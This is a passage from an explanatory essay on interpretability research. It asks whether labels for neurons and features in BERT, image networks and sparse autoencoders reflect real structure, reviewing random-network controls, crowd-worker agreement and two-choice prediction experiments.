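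The researchers did find signs that directions in BERT can have a stable meaning. For each neuron, they divided the sentences in each of four collections into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often each of 915 common words and symbols appeared in each group. By chance, a count would rise or fall steadily across all five groups in 2 of the 120 possible orders, or 1.7% of the time. In each collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. For about 1.6% of pairs, the count rose in all four collections or fell in all four, which would almost never happen by chance.

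The quotation mark and words like "can", "is", "are" and "was" changed most often in this way. A rater who reads ten sentences is unlikely to notice that they contain "can" slightly more often than usual. So neuron 221 may respond to something consistent that is unrelated to all three labels. It may instead be polysemantic, and the top examples aren't enough to determine which.

### How much weight the result can bear

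The experiment was small. With 25 neurons and 33 random directions, the true rate of finding a pattern could be about 20 percentage points higher or lower for neurons than for random directions. Four of the 29 random sets had a pattern, which is consistent with a true rate between about 5% and 30%.

The figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron may be based on very few neurons. The table has 25 neuron lists, split 5, 8, 6 and 6 across the four collections, so if each entry is a separate list, at most five neurons can have a list from every collection. But the raters' individual tallies add up to 204 lists, while two judgements on each of the table's 87 lists make 174, so the raters may have judged some neurons in more collections than the table includes.

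BERT is an old model, and the researchers studied one summary per sentence, a list of 768 numbers from the last layer. They looked informally at two earlier layers and believe the same thing happens there. The 768 numbers can be negative because they don't go through the final step that turns negative sums into zero in the simplest neurons. That step is one reason to expect a single number to mean more than a mixture of several. Neurons in the middle of a current language model, which have a separate activation for each word, could do better than random directions in the same comparison.

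The raters also knew which collection they were reading. Someone who knows that a list comes from Quora can ignore that all ten sentences are questions, which should reduce false patterns, but the same knowledge can suggest themes to look for. The experiment doesn't measure overconfidence, because the raters never had to say how sure they were or predict which new sentences would activate a neuron.

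### Controls with random networks

Since 2021, researchers have extended random controls to whole networks by running the usual labelling method on untrained networks with random weights. In most of this work, language models have replaced the human raters.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations using a large set of directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

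A language model then wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. To score a label, they marked words in new passages. Some of the marked words activated the feature and others didn't, and the language model had to tell which were which using only the label. For the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped. They also fed the trained network fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method doesn't give every label a high score.

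The labels for the random networks were often right, because features in those networks respond to particular words. One responded to "trainers" and another to "small". A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar numbers every time, and a sparse autoencoder can detect that. The trained networks had more features that responded to a range of words with related meanings, especially in later layers, but the average score didn't reflect this difference.

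Some of the labels look like a machine's version of apophenia. In one random network, all the top examples of a feature contained "Stark", as in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions, but the language model's label was about individuals or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

Trained and random networks don't always get similar scores. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work by Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic, on a single-layer network, found clearly higher scores for the trained version. In their own results, random networks also scored relatively low when the models were small, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. They stress that they don't claim sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

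*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects many such cases and takes its name from a well-known one in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. Looking for any of 50 properties in ten sentences has the same problem.

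The paper proposes a simple test. Choose a measure of how good an explanation is, compute it for the real network, and then compute it for $B$ random versions. If $b$ of those do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

We can apply the same formula to a label like Ana's "boats". Suppose seven of her ten sentences fit it. We give her 20 random sets, mixed in with real lists, and record how many sentences her best pattern covers in each. If none of the random sets reaches seven, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If two do, p is 3/21, or about 0.14, and seven matching sentences are no longer strong evidence for her label.

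*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to probes, simple classifiers trained to read a fact off a network's activations. On the same version of BERT that Bolukbasi's group used, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones at every layer with accuracy well above chance. But they weren't significantly more accurate at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

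The trained network sometimes passes the test easily. When probes used a small Pythia model to predict where named places are on the map, the model's later layers clearly outperformed the random versions. The paper also exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. Labels that researchers publish as findings about the network should pass, unlike those they write down to test later, which don't have to.

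### Controls with random features and useless examples

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised only the directions, as in the BERT experiment. They used Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. A language model wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 top examples, then used the label to sort 100 new passages by whether they activated the feature. Half of them did, so guessing would get half right.

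Labels for a normally trained sparse autoencoder had an average accuracy of 0.90. The average was 0.88 for a version in which each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that starting direction. These features were not entirely random, because their directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder, which determines which text activates a feature, could train freely.

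When Korznikov and colleagues fixed that part at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This version most resembles a random direction in BERT, and its random features did much worse than the trained ones. The results may differ because the BERT raters only had to find something that a few top sentences shared, whereas these labels had to work on new passages, including some that activated the feature only weakly.

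Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran a control with human participants in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They used the two-choice prediction task with images, showing participants the images that excite a unit most and those that excite it least. In the control, they replaced the most exciting images with ones from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to.

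Participants should then have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50, an older image network, and 53.6% on units from a vision transformer, a newer type of network. Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination, because participants could still see the images that activated the unit least and use them to work out what it does not respond to. An earlier study with the normal version of the task had reported 83% for ResNet-50, which is 33 points above guessing but only 23 points above the score with useless top examples.

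## Image units described by several people: how far the labels agree

In the BERT experiment, two raters often disagreed over whether a random set of sentences had any pattern. Even when people agree that there is a pattern, they may disagree about what it is. Measuring how often this happens requires labels from several people for the same unit.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did this for 20,272 units in image networks, with three people describing each one. They used the descriptions to train MILAN, a program that writes labels automatically, and called the dataset MILANNOTATIONS. (On their project page, Hernandez and colleagues give 17,000 units but nearly 60,000 descriptions, which fits the higher figure better.)

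### Three descriptions for each unit

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, wrote the descriptions. Each worker saw the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and summarised everything inside those regions in one sentence. According to the instructions, the regions might all show the same thing or "might show several different things". Workers spent about 30 seconds on each unit and earned 8 cents per unit. Their descriptions average 4.5 words.

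The instructions help with one of Ana's problems. She dismissed the two tenancy agreements as noise, but these workers knew that the answer might include a second kind of content. One described a unit as "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". However, the instructions didn't mention that the regions might have nothing in common, so we can't tell from the dataset how often workers would have said so.

The units come from seven networks. AlexNet and ResNet152 classify images, BigGAN generates them, and DINO is a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. Agreement is the average similarity between descriptions of the same unit, on a measure called BERTScore:

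| Network | Training images | Units | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet (objects) | 1,152 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet | Places365 (scenes) | 1,376 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 3,904 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | 3,904 | 0.17 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | 3,744 | 0.26 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | 4,992 | 0.24 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 1,200 | 0.23 |

These numbers look low, but they aren't percentages of agreement, and they aren't kappas either.

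### What BERTScore measures

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, wanted to compare sentences by meaning instead of by shared words. Their method uses a language model such as BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. Each word in one sentence is then paired with the most similar word in the other. If the first sentence has $m$ words, the second has $n$, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between word $i$ of the first and word $j$ of the second, the averages in the two directions are

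$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\, s_{ij}$$

and the score is $F = 2PR/(P+R)$.

Suppose Ana writes "boats" and Ben writes "things at sea", and the similarities of "boats" to Ben's three words are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.88 (invented numbers). Ana's one word scores 0.88, its best match. Ben's three words can only match "boats", so they average 0.82. The final score is the average of 0.88 and 0.82, which is 0.85.

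That sounds like strong agreement, but two unrelated sentences might score nearly as high. In practice the cosines fall in a narrow range, possibly because of how language models arrange words in space. Each word is also matched with its closest counterpart, even when the two are not very similar. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They compute the average score $b$ of a million random pairs of sentences from the web and convert each score $F$ to $(F - b)/(1 - b)$, so that a typical random pair gets 0. If $b$ were 0.83, Ana and Ben's 0.85 would become about 0.1, although their labels mean almost the same thing.

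Hernandez and colleagues don't say which version of the score they used, but it was almost certainly the rescaled one. In their paper, labels from an older automatic method scored only 0.01 to 0.03 against the human descriptions, and unrescaled scores are hardly ever that low. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) compares descriptions of 103 of the ResNet152 units and reports an average score of 0.848.

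The workers' descriptions of a unit resembled each other more than random web sentences do. That is a weak standard, and descriptions of different units would probably meet it too, because they are all short phrases about visible things. A better control would be how closely descriptions of different units resemble each other, but the paper doesn't report this.

Bai and colleagues ran a cruder control, and the result reflects badly on the dataset. They gave every unit the same label, "depictions", and scored it against the workers' descriptions. It scored 0.854, slightly higher than the 0.848 that the workers' descriptions scored against each other, even though Bai and colleagues had picked units for which two of the three descriptions were similar. On a second measure of similarity, the workers and "depictions" scored almost the same (0.788 and 0.786), and on a third, "depictions" scored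 much higher (0.25 against 0.12).

They attribute the low scores to noise and disagreement among the workers, and conclude that the dataset is unreliable for comparing labelling methods. But the measures may also be at fault, since a low score isn't good evidence that people disagree if the measure can't distinguish a person's description from a word that fits any picture.

The differences between networks are also hard to interpret. Hernandez and colleagues take them as a sign that some networks have clearer top examples than others. The workers' vocabulary could also affect how often their labels agree. Adjectives make up 18% to 27% of the words for the AlexNet trained on scenes, depending on the layer, but only 6% to 11% for the ResNet152 trained on the same images. If many of those adjectives are colours, the workers had fewer words to choose from and would have matched more often by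 chance.

### Different words, different breadth, different concepts

The descriptions themselves are more informative than the scores. These are three of the units that the paper uses as illustrations:

| Unit | One worker | Another | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, layer 3, unit 460 | objects that are in pairs | two of the same object next to each other | the edge of two round things next to each other |
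| ResNet152, layer 4, unit 1335 | chains, poles and animals | long, thin objects | brown snakes |
| AlexNet, layer 2, unit 160 | red objects | bright red and yellow objects | bright glowing areas that include yellow |

The first two descriptions of unit 460 differ only in wording. The third is narrower, because it would exclude two books on a shelf, but all three workers noticed pairs.

The workers who described unit 1335 may also have noticed the same thing at different levels of generality, since chains, poles and snakes are all long and thin. But the descriptions lead to different predictions. A garden hose fits only "long, thin objects", and a sleeping cat fits only "chains, poles and animals".

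"Red objects" and "bright glowing areas that include yellow" are different concepts, because a brick fits only the first and a yellow lamp only the second. The remaining description overlaps with both, so each worker may have described a different part of what the pictures share.

The paper doesn't count how often each kind of difference occurs. Some differences come from workers' carelessness rather than from the unit. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate four labels for a unit and then choose the best one. In about a quarter of the responses, the worker chose a label they had just rated below another. Those workers each had at least 10,000 approved tasks, while Hernandez and colleagues required only 100.

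### Sorting first and naming afterwards

Having people sort pictures into groups avoids the problem of comparing sentences, because the groups can be compared without looking at their names. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, with five people and photographs of 12 bird species.

The researchers started with a network that recognises species. For each of the 12 species, they trained a small extra network to reproduce the original's score for that species from five units instead of 4,096. For each photograph, they kept the fewest units that supplied at least 90% of the evidence in favour of the species, and made a heat map for each unit showing which part of the photograph activated it. This gave 1,502 heat maps, which they call significant activations. The five people saw the maps one species at a time, without knowing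 which unit each map belonged to. They sorted the maps into groups with names like "eye" and "wing", and could leave out any they couldn't place.

Maps that all five people named were the largest class, and maps that nobody named were the second largest. For most species, each person left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. This suggests that people were not finding meaning everywhere, since they would then have named nearly every map, or at least left out different ones. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background. But part of the agreement may come from the instructions, which told people not to create a group for only one or two images.

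To compare two people's groups, the researchers paired the groups one to one to maximize overlap. On average, 78% of the maps that both people had named fell into paired groups. When one person's group could match several of the other's (one person's "wing" might be another's "open wing" and "closed wing"), the average rose to 91%.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, but their summaries of one person's groups allow a rough estimate for two species. For the black-capped vireo, that person put about 90% of the named maps under "eye". Two people sorting at random into groups of those sizes would match on about 82% of the maps, and the actual average was hardly better, at 86%. For the crested auklet, the same person spread the maps over wing, beak, crown, neck and feet. Random sorting would match on only about 28% of those maps, but the actual average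 was 82%, so people really did see the same groups.

The names agreed less than the groups. Among matched groups, the names meant exactly the same thing 57% of the time (counting "beak" and "nose" as the same). For the green jay, the groups matched 77% of the time, but only 37% of the matched groups had equivalent names. This is direct evidence that people can sort pictures the same way but describe them differently.

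When two names counted as agreeing if one included the other, overall agreement rose from 57% to 98%. This standard is generous, because "wing" and "wing and eye" pass. It would also pass "boats" and "boats and tenancy agreements", although Ana's error was to leave out the tenancy agreements.

People's groups matched each other better than they matched the network's units. Only about half of the named maps from a unit belonged to that unit's most common group, and about two thirds of the maps in a group came from a single unit. So all five people could recognise "wing" as a category even if it didn't match what any one unit responds to.

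### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Agreement is good evidence when people make their mistakes independently. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had nine Mechanical Turk workers judge whether each of 300 images contained a given concept. The concepts were clear, such as lizards, but the workers were still wrong about 13% of the time.

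If 1% of images contain a lizard, a single worker's yes is usually wrong, because the few errors on lizards are swamped by errors on everything else:

$$P(\text{lizard} \mid \text{one yes}) = \frac{0.87 \times 0.01}{0.87 \times 0.01 + 0.13 \times 0.99} \approx 0.06$$

If three workers all say yes, we replace 0.87 and 0.13 with their cubes, and the probability rises to 0.75. Agreement among three workers is therefore fairly good evidence, even though each worker alone is a poor source. The calculation assumes that workers err independently, which is reasonable for slips of attention.

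When people label a unit from the same list, their agreement shows that they read the list correctly, but they can still all be wrong about the unit. Suppose a unit responds to vehicles, but its top ten sentences are all about boats. Ana and Ben will both write "boats", and a hundred more raters probably would too, because they would all see the same unrepresentative list.

Asking a new group of people whether the label fits the list wouldn't expose the mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues criticise this common check because it measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label. It ignores whether other inputs that fit the label activate the unit, and what happens at lower activations. They propose to measure the correlation across all inputs between the unit's activation $a$ and the presence of the labelled concept $c$ (1 if present, 0 if not):

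$$\rho = \frac{\text{mean of } (a - \mu_a)(c - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. In the invented collection, 10,000 boat sentences have activations around 6 and 40,000 sentences about other vehicles have activations around 5. If the other 950,000 sentences are around 0, all with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.38 for "boats" and 0.75 for "vehicles". Both labels fit all ten top examples perfectly.

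This check is expensive because somebody has to look for the concept in inputs unrelated to the list. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three workers check every image in a dataset for a single label would cost about $600. They cut the cost roughly 150-fold by mostly showing workers the images that affect the correlation most, and by combining the answers with the kind of calculation used above for lizards.

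Disagreement can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose 1% of sentences fit Ana's "boats", 1.2% fit Ben's "things at sea", and 0.9% fit both. The two labels share no words, but they make different predictions for only 0.4% of sentences. Most of that agreement is about sentences that fit neither label, which kappa corrects for:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.996 - 0.978}{1 - 0.978} \approx 0.82$$

Ana and Ben agree very well by this measure, though BERTScore might rate their labels about as similar as a random pair. Neither MILANNOTATIONS nor the bird experiment includes such a test, in which people apply their own labels to new images and researchers compare the predictions, so we can't tell how many of the differences between the workers' descriptions matter. "Objects that are in pairs" and "two of the same object next to each other" would almost always lead to the same prediction, but "brown snakes"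 and "long, thin objects" would lead to different predictions for a garden hose.

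## Choosing which new image excites a unit: accuracy and confidence

Predictions about a unit, unlike descriptions of it, are either right or wrong. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test how well people can predict the activations of units in the middle of an image network. Its results are the strongest evidence that people learn something real from top examples.

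### What happens in a trial

The network was Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), which classifies photographs. Each unit was one channel, and its activation for an image was the average over all positions.

In the full version of the task, the screen shows 20 pictures. The nine on the right activate the unit very strongly, and the nine on the left come from the bottom of its range. The two in the middle are new photographs, one from near the top of the unit's ranking and one from the bottom. The participant chooses the one that activates the unit strongly.

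Each of the two photographs has the numbers 1 ("not confident"), 2 ("somewhat confident") and 3 ("very confident") next to it. The participant clicks one number to both choose a photograph and rate their confidence. A green frame then appears around the correct photograph. There is no time limit.

The researchers told people with no background in the field that the nine images on the right were "favorite images" of a computer program, and asked which of the two new images would be another favorite. On the project page, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) phrase the question more simply, as which central image is more similar to those on the right. Participants never write a label or say what the nine images have in common.

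The examples were either natural photographs from ImageNet or synthetic images, which a program adjusts step by step to make the unit's activation as high or as low as possible. The two new images in the middle were always natural photographs. In a third version, participants saw only those two photographs.

Ten people familiar with image networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. The second experiment covered 80 units and had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people.

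### How often people chose correctly

| Examples on the screen | Natural photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Without any examples, participants scored close to 50%, so they could tell almost nothing from the two new photographs alone. A person who saw only imaginary patterns in the examples would also score about 50%. Apophenia therefore can't explain a score of 92%. Even a single natural photograph raised accuracy to 73%.

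The researchers had included natural photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better than synthetic images, which activate a unit about ten times as strongly. In this task, at least, the stronger activation didn't help people predict how the unit would respond to real photographs, although one argument for synthetic images is that they show more precisely what a unit responds to.

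Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With only 23 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

They also checked whether the units researchers like to show in publications are unusually easy. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were hand-picked because they looked interpretable. Participants did slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen units, but the difference wasn't significant for natural photographs (p = 0.59) or for synthetic images (p = 0.18). It was significant when the two kinds of example were combined (p = 0.035), so hand-picking probably has a small effect.

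Some units were much harder than others. For one of them, four of the ten participants were right with natural photographs and nine with synthetic images. For another it was the other way round. The easy units tended to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while the hard ones often had very varied examples. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and don't know how the participants did it.

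### The same test on more networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, moved the task online and ran it on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million weights) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). They tested about 84 units from each network, and 30 Mechanical Turk workers judged every unit with each kind of example. The main results use 76,000 answers from workers who passed attention checks.

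With natural photographs, accuracy was about 80% for every network. People did no better on larger networks, or on networks trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, though most differences between networks weren't significant. Natural photographs again led to higher accuracy than synthetic images on every network where the researchers compared them.

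The online workers scored well below the 92% reached in the laboratory. Harder pairs can't be the reason, because Zimmermann and colleagues picked the new photographs from the extremes of ImageNet's training set, which has over a million images, whereas the earlier experiment used a set of 50,000. The laboratory participants may have been more careful. They sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest, and the researchers made sure that each of them understood the task before starting.

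### How sure people were

In Borowski and colleagues' first laboratory experiment, participants were much more confident in their correct answers with natural photographs than with synthetic images (p < 0.001). They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with natural photographs. The second experiment replicated the first. The appendix charts the confidence ratings separately for correct answers, wrong answers and all answers.

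In their text, they compare the two kinds of example, and confidence was higher for the kind with higher accuracy. This is encouraging, because Rahnev notes in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* that although confidence in perceptual tasks typically follows accuracy, researchers have found many conditions that raise confidence without raising accuracy. Still, a difference between conditions doesn't show resolution, which requires comparing confidence on right and wrong answers within the same condition.

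Zimmermann and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing the accuracy of answers given with the lowest and highest confidence ratings. With natural photographs, the confident answers were right more often for almost all the networks. With synthetic images, this was true for two networks at most. People therefore had some idea of when they were right if they judged from natural examples, but little or none if they judged from synthetic ones. Part of this difference may arise because accuracy was lower with synthetic images, which left less room for it to vary with confidence.

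Even the result for natural photographs has several possible explanations, because it pools answers from many people and many units. Suppose Ana rates her confidence as 1 on every answer and gets 70% right, while Ben rates his as 3 on every answer and gets 90% right. Confident answers would be more accurate in the pooled data, even though neither rater can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones.

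Zimmermann and colleagues released data that can be used to separate these explanations. Their dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), records the choice, confidence rating and reaction time for each answer. This is enough to calculate accuracy at all three confidence levels, both for each unit and overall, whereas the published comparison is a chart of only the highest and lowest levels. For the laboratory experiments, Bethge Lab's public code repository, *testing_visualizations*, describes programs for selecting and generating the images but does not describe any participants' answers.

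With natural photographs, participants' confidence ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers to some extent. The experiments can't show whether participants were overconfident, because the ratings were verbal steps rather than probabilities.

Borowski and colleagues also asked people how intuitive they found the synthetic images as an explanation of the natural ones, on a scale from −100 to +100. Each person rated the same three units, all hand-picked to be interpretable. Ratings varied widely between people, and the averages were close to zero. When participants in the second experiment rated the units again at the end, the average had risen significantly for only one of the three.

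So people did much better than chance with images that they rated, on average, as neither intuitive nor unintuitive. This is slight evidence against the idea that they overrate their understanding. But they were rating the images, not their own accuracy, and the three units weren't among those they judged in the main task.

Two features of the task make it a poor guide to how confident people are when they label units in practice. One is the green frame, which showed participants after every trial whether they had been right. Lay participants in particular said that this helped them find new strategies. Like weather forecasters, participants could also use the feedback to adjust their confidence, but Ana gets no such feedback.

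Also, participants rated their confidence in their choice of image, not in a label. A person can be very sure, and right, that the photograph of a frog belongs with the nine images on the right and still have no idea what the unit responds to. Ana's confidence in the label "boats" is confidence in a much broader claim about what the unit responds to.

### Why the pairs are easy

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible because they wanted an upper limit on how much the examples help. They ranked the 50,000 photographs by how strongly they activated the unit. The correct answer always came from the top 110 and the wrong one from the bottom 20, so participants never had to choose between two photographs that activate the unit to similar degrees.

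The lowest-ranked photographs can also have a theme of their own. The researchers recorded activations before the step that turns negative sums into zero, so these photographs are the ones with the most negative sums, not a random set that fails to activate the unit. For some of the easy units, one set of examples showed dogs and the other humans, or one showed food and the other cats.

This gives the participant two chances to get a trial right. She can recognise that one photograph belongs with the set on the right, or that the other belongs with the set on the left. Suppose she manages each of these 60% of the time, independently, and guesses when she manages neither. Her accuracy will be

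$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.92$$

This matches the laboratory result, though she recognises what excites the unit in only 60% of trials. If she could use only the set on the right, she would score 80%. The 60% is an invented figure, but several participants described this strategy, saying the choice was trivial once they had identified the photograph from the bottom of the range. The strategy also fits the control with useless top examples, in which people still scored above 50%.

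A computer program with no label at all can do the task too. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, wrote one that compares each new photograph $q$ with the nine top examples $x_1, \ldots, x_9$ and takes the closest match:

$$\text{score}(q) = \max_{k = 1, \ldots, 9} \; \text{sim}(q, x_k)$$

Here "sim" is a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. The program chooses the new photograph with the higher score. Klindt and colleagues found that the program's accuracy was often at its maximum, so it couldn't be used to tell units apart. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later developed an automatic score for units that correlates well with the human results (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*).

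The program's success means that a right answer can come from matching the new image to a single example. This is a sensible way to use the examples, because if a unit responds to stripes, striped pictures look alike. But if a unit responds to both boats and tenancy agreements, Ana could match a new tenancy agreement to one of the two agreements on her list, even though her label leaves them out. The examples stay on the screen throughout, so the task tests how useful they are, not how useful a label would be to someone who has never seen them.

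### Less extreme images

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how far people's understanding reaches by making the pairs harder for two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on 400 million images. The examples still came from the extremes of each unit's activation, but the new photographs were less extreme. At the first level of difficulty, the correct answer was at the 99th percentile, so it activated the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. At the next two levels, it was at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The wrong answers were at the 1st, 5th and 15th percentiles.

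Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic examples, it fell close to chance when the new images were only slightly less extreme. Klindt and colleagues' program also became less accurate as the new images became less extreme. High accuracy on a unit in the easy task did little to predict how far accuracy on that unit would fall. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is relatively limited.

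This can happen with the invented unit that responds to all vehicles, but somewhat more to boats. Ana has seen ten boats and uses only the label "boats". If one of the two new sentences is about a boat, she picks it, and otherwise she guesses. Ben has the correct label, "vehicles", and uses it the same way.

| Where the correct sentence comes from | Ana ("boats") | Ben ("vehicles") |
|---|---|---|
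| Just below the ten top examples | 95% | 100% |
| 99th percentile | 66% | 100% |
| 95th percentile | 50% | 70% |

In the easy task, Ana does almost as well as Ben, because about nine in ten of the sentences just below the top ten are also about boats. At the 99th percentile, only about three in ten are about boats, and her score shows that her label is too narrow. If she expected to keep getting 95% right, she would be badly overconfident, which the easy task would not have revealed.

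At the 95th percentile, even Ben gets only 70%. His label is still correct, but most sentences at this level aren't about vehicles and just happen to activate the unit a little. So a low score on less extreme inputs can mean either that the label is wrong or that the inputs don't contain what it describes.

Zimmermann and colleagues also considered that the test would be unfair if a unit's highest activations formed a separate peak, because the examples would come from that peak and the harder photographs would not. They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they expect the harder photographs to reflect the same behaviour as the extreme ones.

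This is reassuring for units that respond to something common or that comes in degrees, such as a colour or a texture, but less so for units with a rare trigger. ImageNet sorts its photographs into 1,000 categories. If a unit responded to only one of them, about 0.1% of the photographs would show what excites it, too few to produce a visible peak on a plot of the whole set. A photograph at the 99th percentile would then almost certainly show something else, and knowing the correct label wouldn't help someone choose it. The plots also came from a different network from the two in the harder test.

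The experiments don't show how much of the drop comes from labels that are too narrow and how much from photographs that don't contain the trigger. Either way, a score of 80% or 92% applies only to the extremes. Zimmermann and colleagues also don't report whether confidence fell along with accuracy, which would show whether people notice when they no longer understand a unit.

### Answering from the subject of the pictures

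A person may also answer correctly by recognizing only the general subject of the pictures. Zimmermann and colleagues mention that the top photographs for a unit that responds to feathers would probably all show birds, so a person can't tell whether feathers, beaks or blue sky excite it. She can still do the two-choice task without knowing this. If the nine images on the right show birds and the nine on the left show cars, she can pick the new photograph with a bird.

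*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) examined this shortcut in three online experiments with 481 participants. In one extreme trial, the images on the left, which activate the neuron least, suggest monkeys, so it's easy to conclude that the neuron doesn't detect monkeys and choose the photograph without one. But it's hard to say what the images on the right, which activate the neuron most, have in common, so the participant answers correctly while learning almost nothing about the neuron.

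To make the shortcut harder to use, they matched the subjects of the two sets. They looked up the ImageNet categories of the nine top images, such as a breed of dog, and searched for nine images in the same categories among the 400 that activate the unit least. If there weren't enough, they moved up to a broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, and searched again. They found matched sets for 79 of the 80 ResNet50 units within four rounds and dropped the other unit.

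They also compared neurons with directions. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activate it most and recorded the activations of the whole layer. These form a table $A$ with one row per image and one column per neuron. A method called non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers in them, whose product is as close as possible to the original:

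$$A \approx Z D^{\top}$$

Each of the ten columns of $D$ is a direction, and each row of $Z$ holds the amounts of those ten directions in one image. Colin and colleagues kept the direction that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. The hope is that if a neuron responds to several unrelated things, this direction will pick out one of them. Some participants then judged top examples for the neurons and others judged top examples for the directions:

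| Network and contrast images | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, subjects not matched | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, subjects matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, subjects matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

On ResNet50, matching the subjects lowered accuracy for neurons by 2.6 percentage points and raised it for directions by 1.6, so the gap between the two grew from 4.7 points to 8.9. The margins of error that Colin and colleagues give imply a rough 95% range of 1 to 7 points for this growth, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The rise for directions alone is small enough to be due to chance.

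When nine images excite a unit for unrelated reasons, a person can't find one pattern that covers them all, but she can still choose correctly if the images on the left have an obvious subject, as in the trial with the monkeys. Matching the subjects removes some of that help, and accuracy falls. When the nine images share a pattern, she can rely on it whether or not the subjects match, which would explain why accuracy for directions didn't fall. The unmatched task therefore probably made neurons look easier to understand than they are and mixed sets harder to spot.

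However, accuracy for neurons fell only modestly, and people still chose correctly about three times out of four. If most right answers had depended on the general subject, accuracy should have dropped much closer to 50%, so people seem to learn a good deal from the examples beyond the subject.

Colin and colleagues are cautious about how far the control works. After looking through the trials by hand, they describe it as only partly successful, and they leave a better version to future research. One likely weakness is that each step up in WordNet makes the match looser. A set of terriers matched with other terriers leaves little to go on, but a set of terriers matched with assorted animals still has an obvious subject. If some participants continued to use the shortcut, the true effect of removing it would be larger than 2.6 points. (A later version of the task avoids the problem by covering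 part of a single image, which keeps the subject the same.)

A control can also remove too much of the subject. If a neuron responds to dogs of every kind, "dogs" is the right label, and a person who chooses an image by its subject has understood the neuron.

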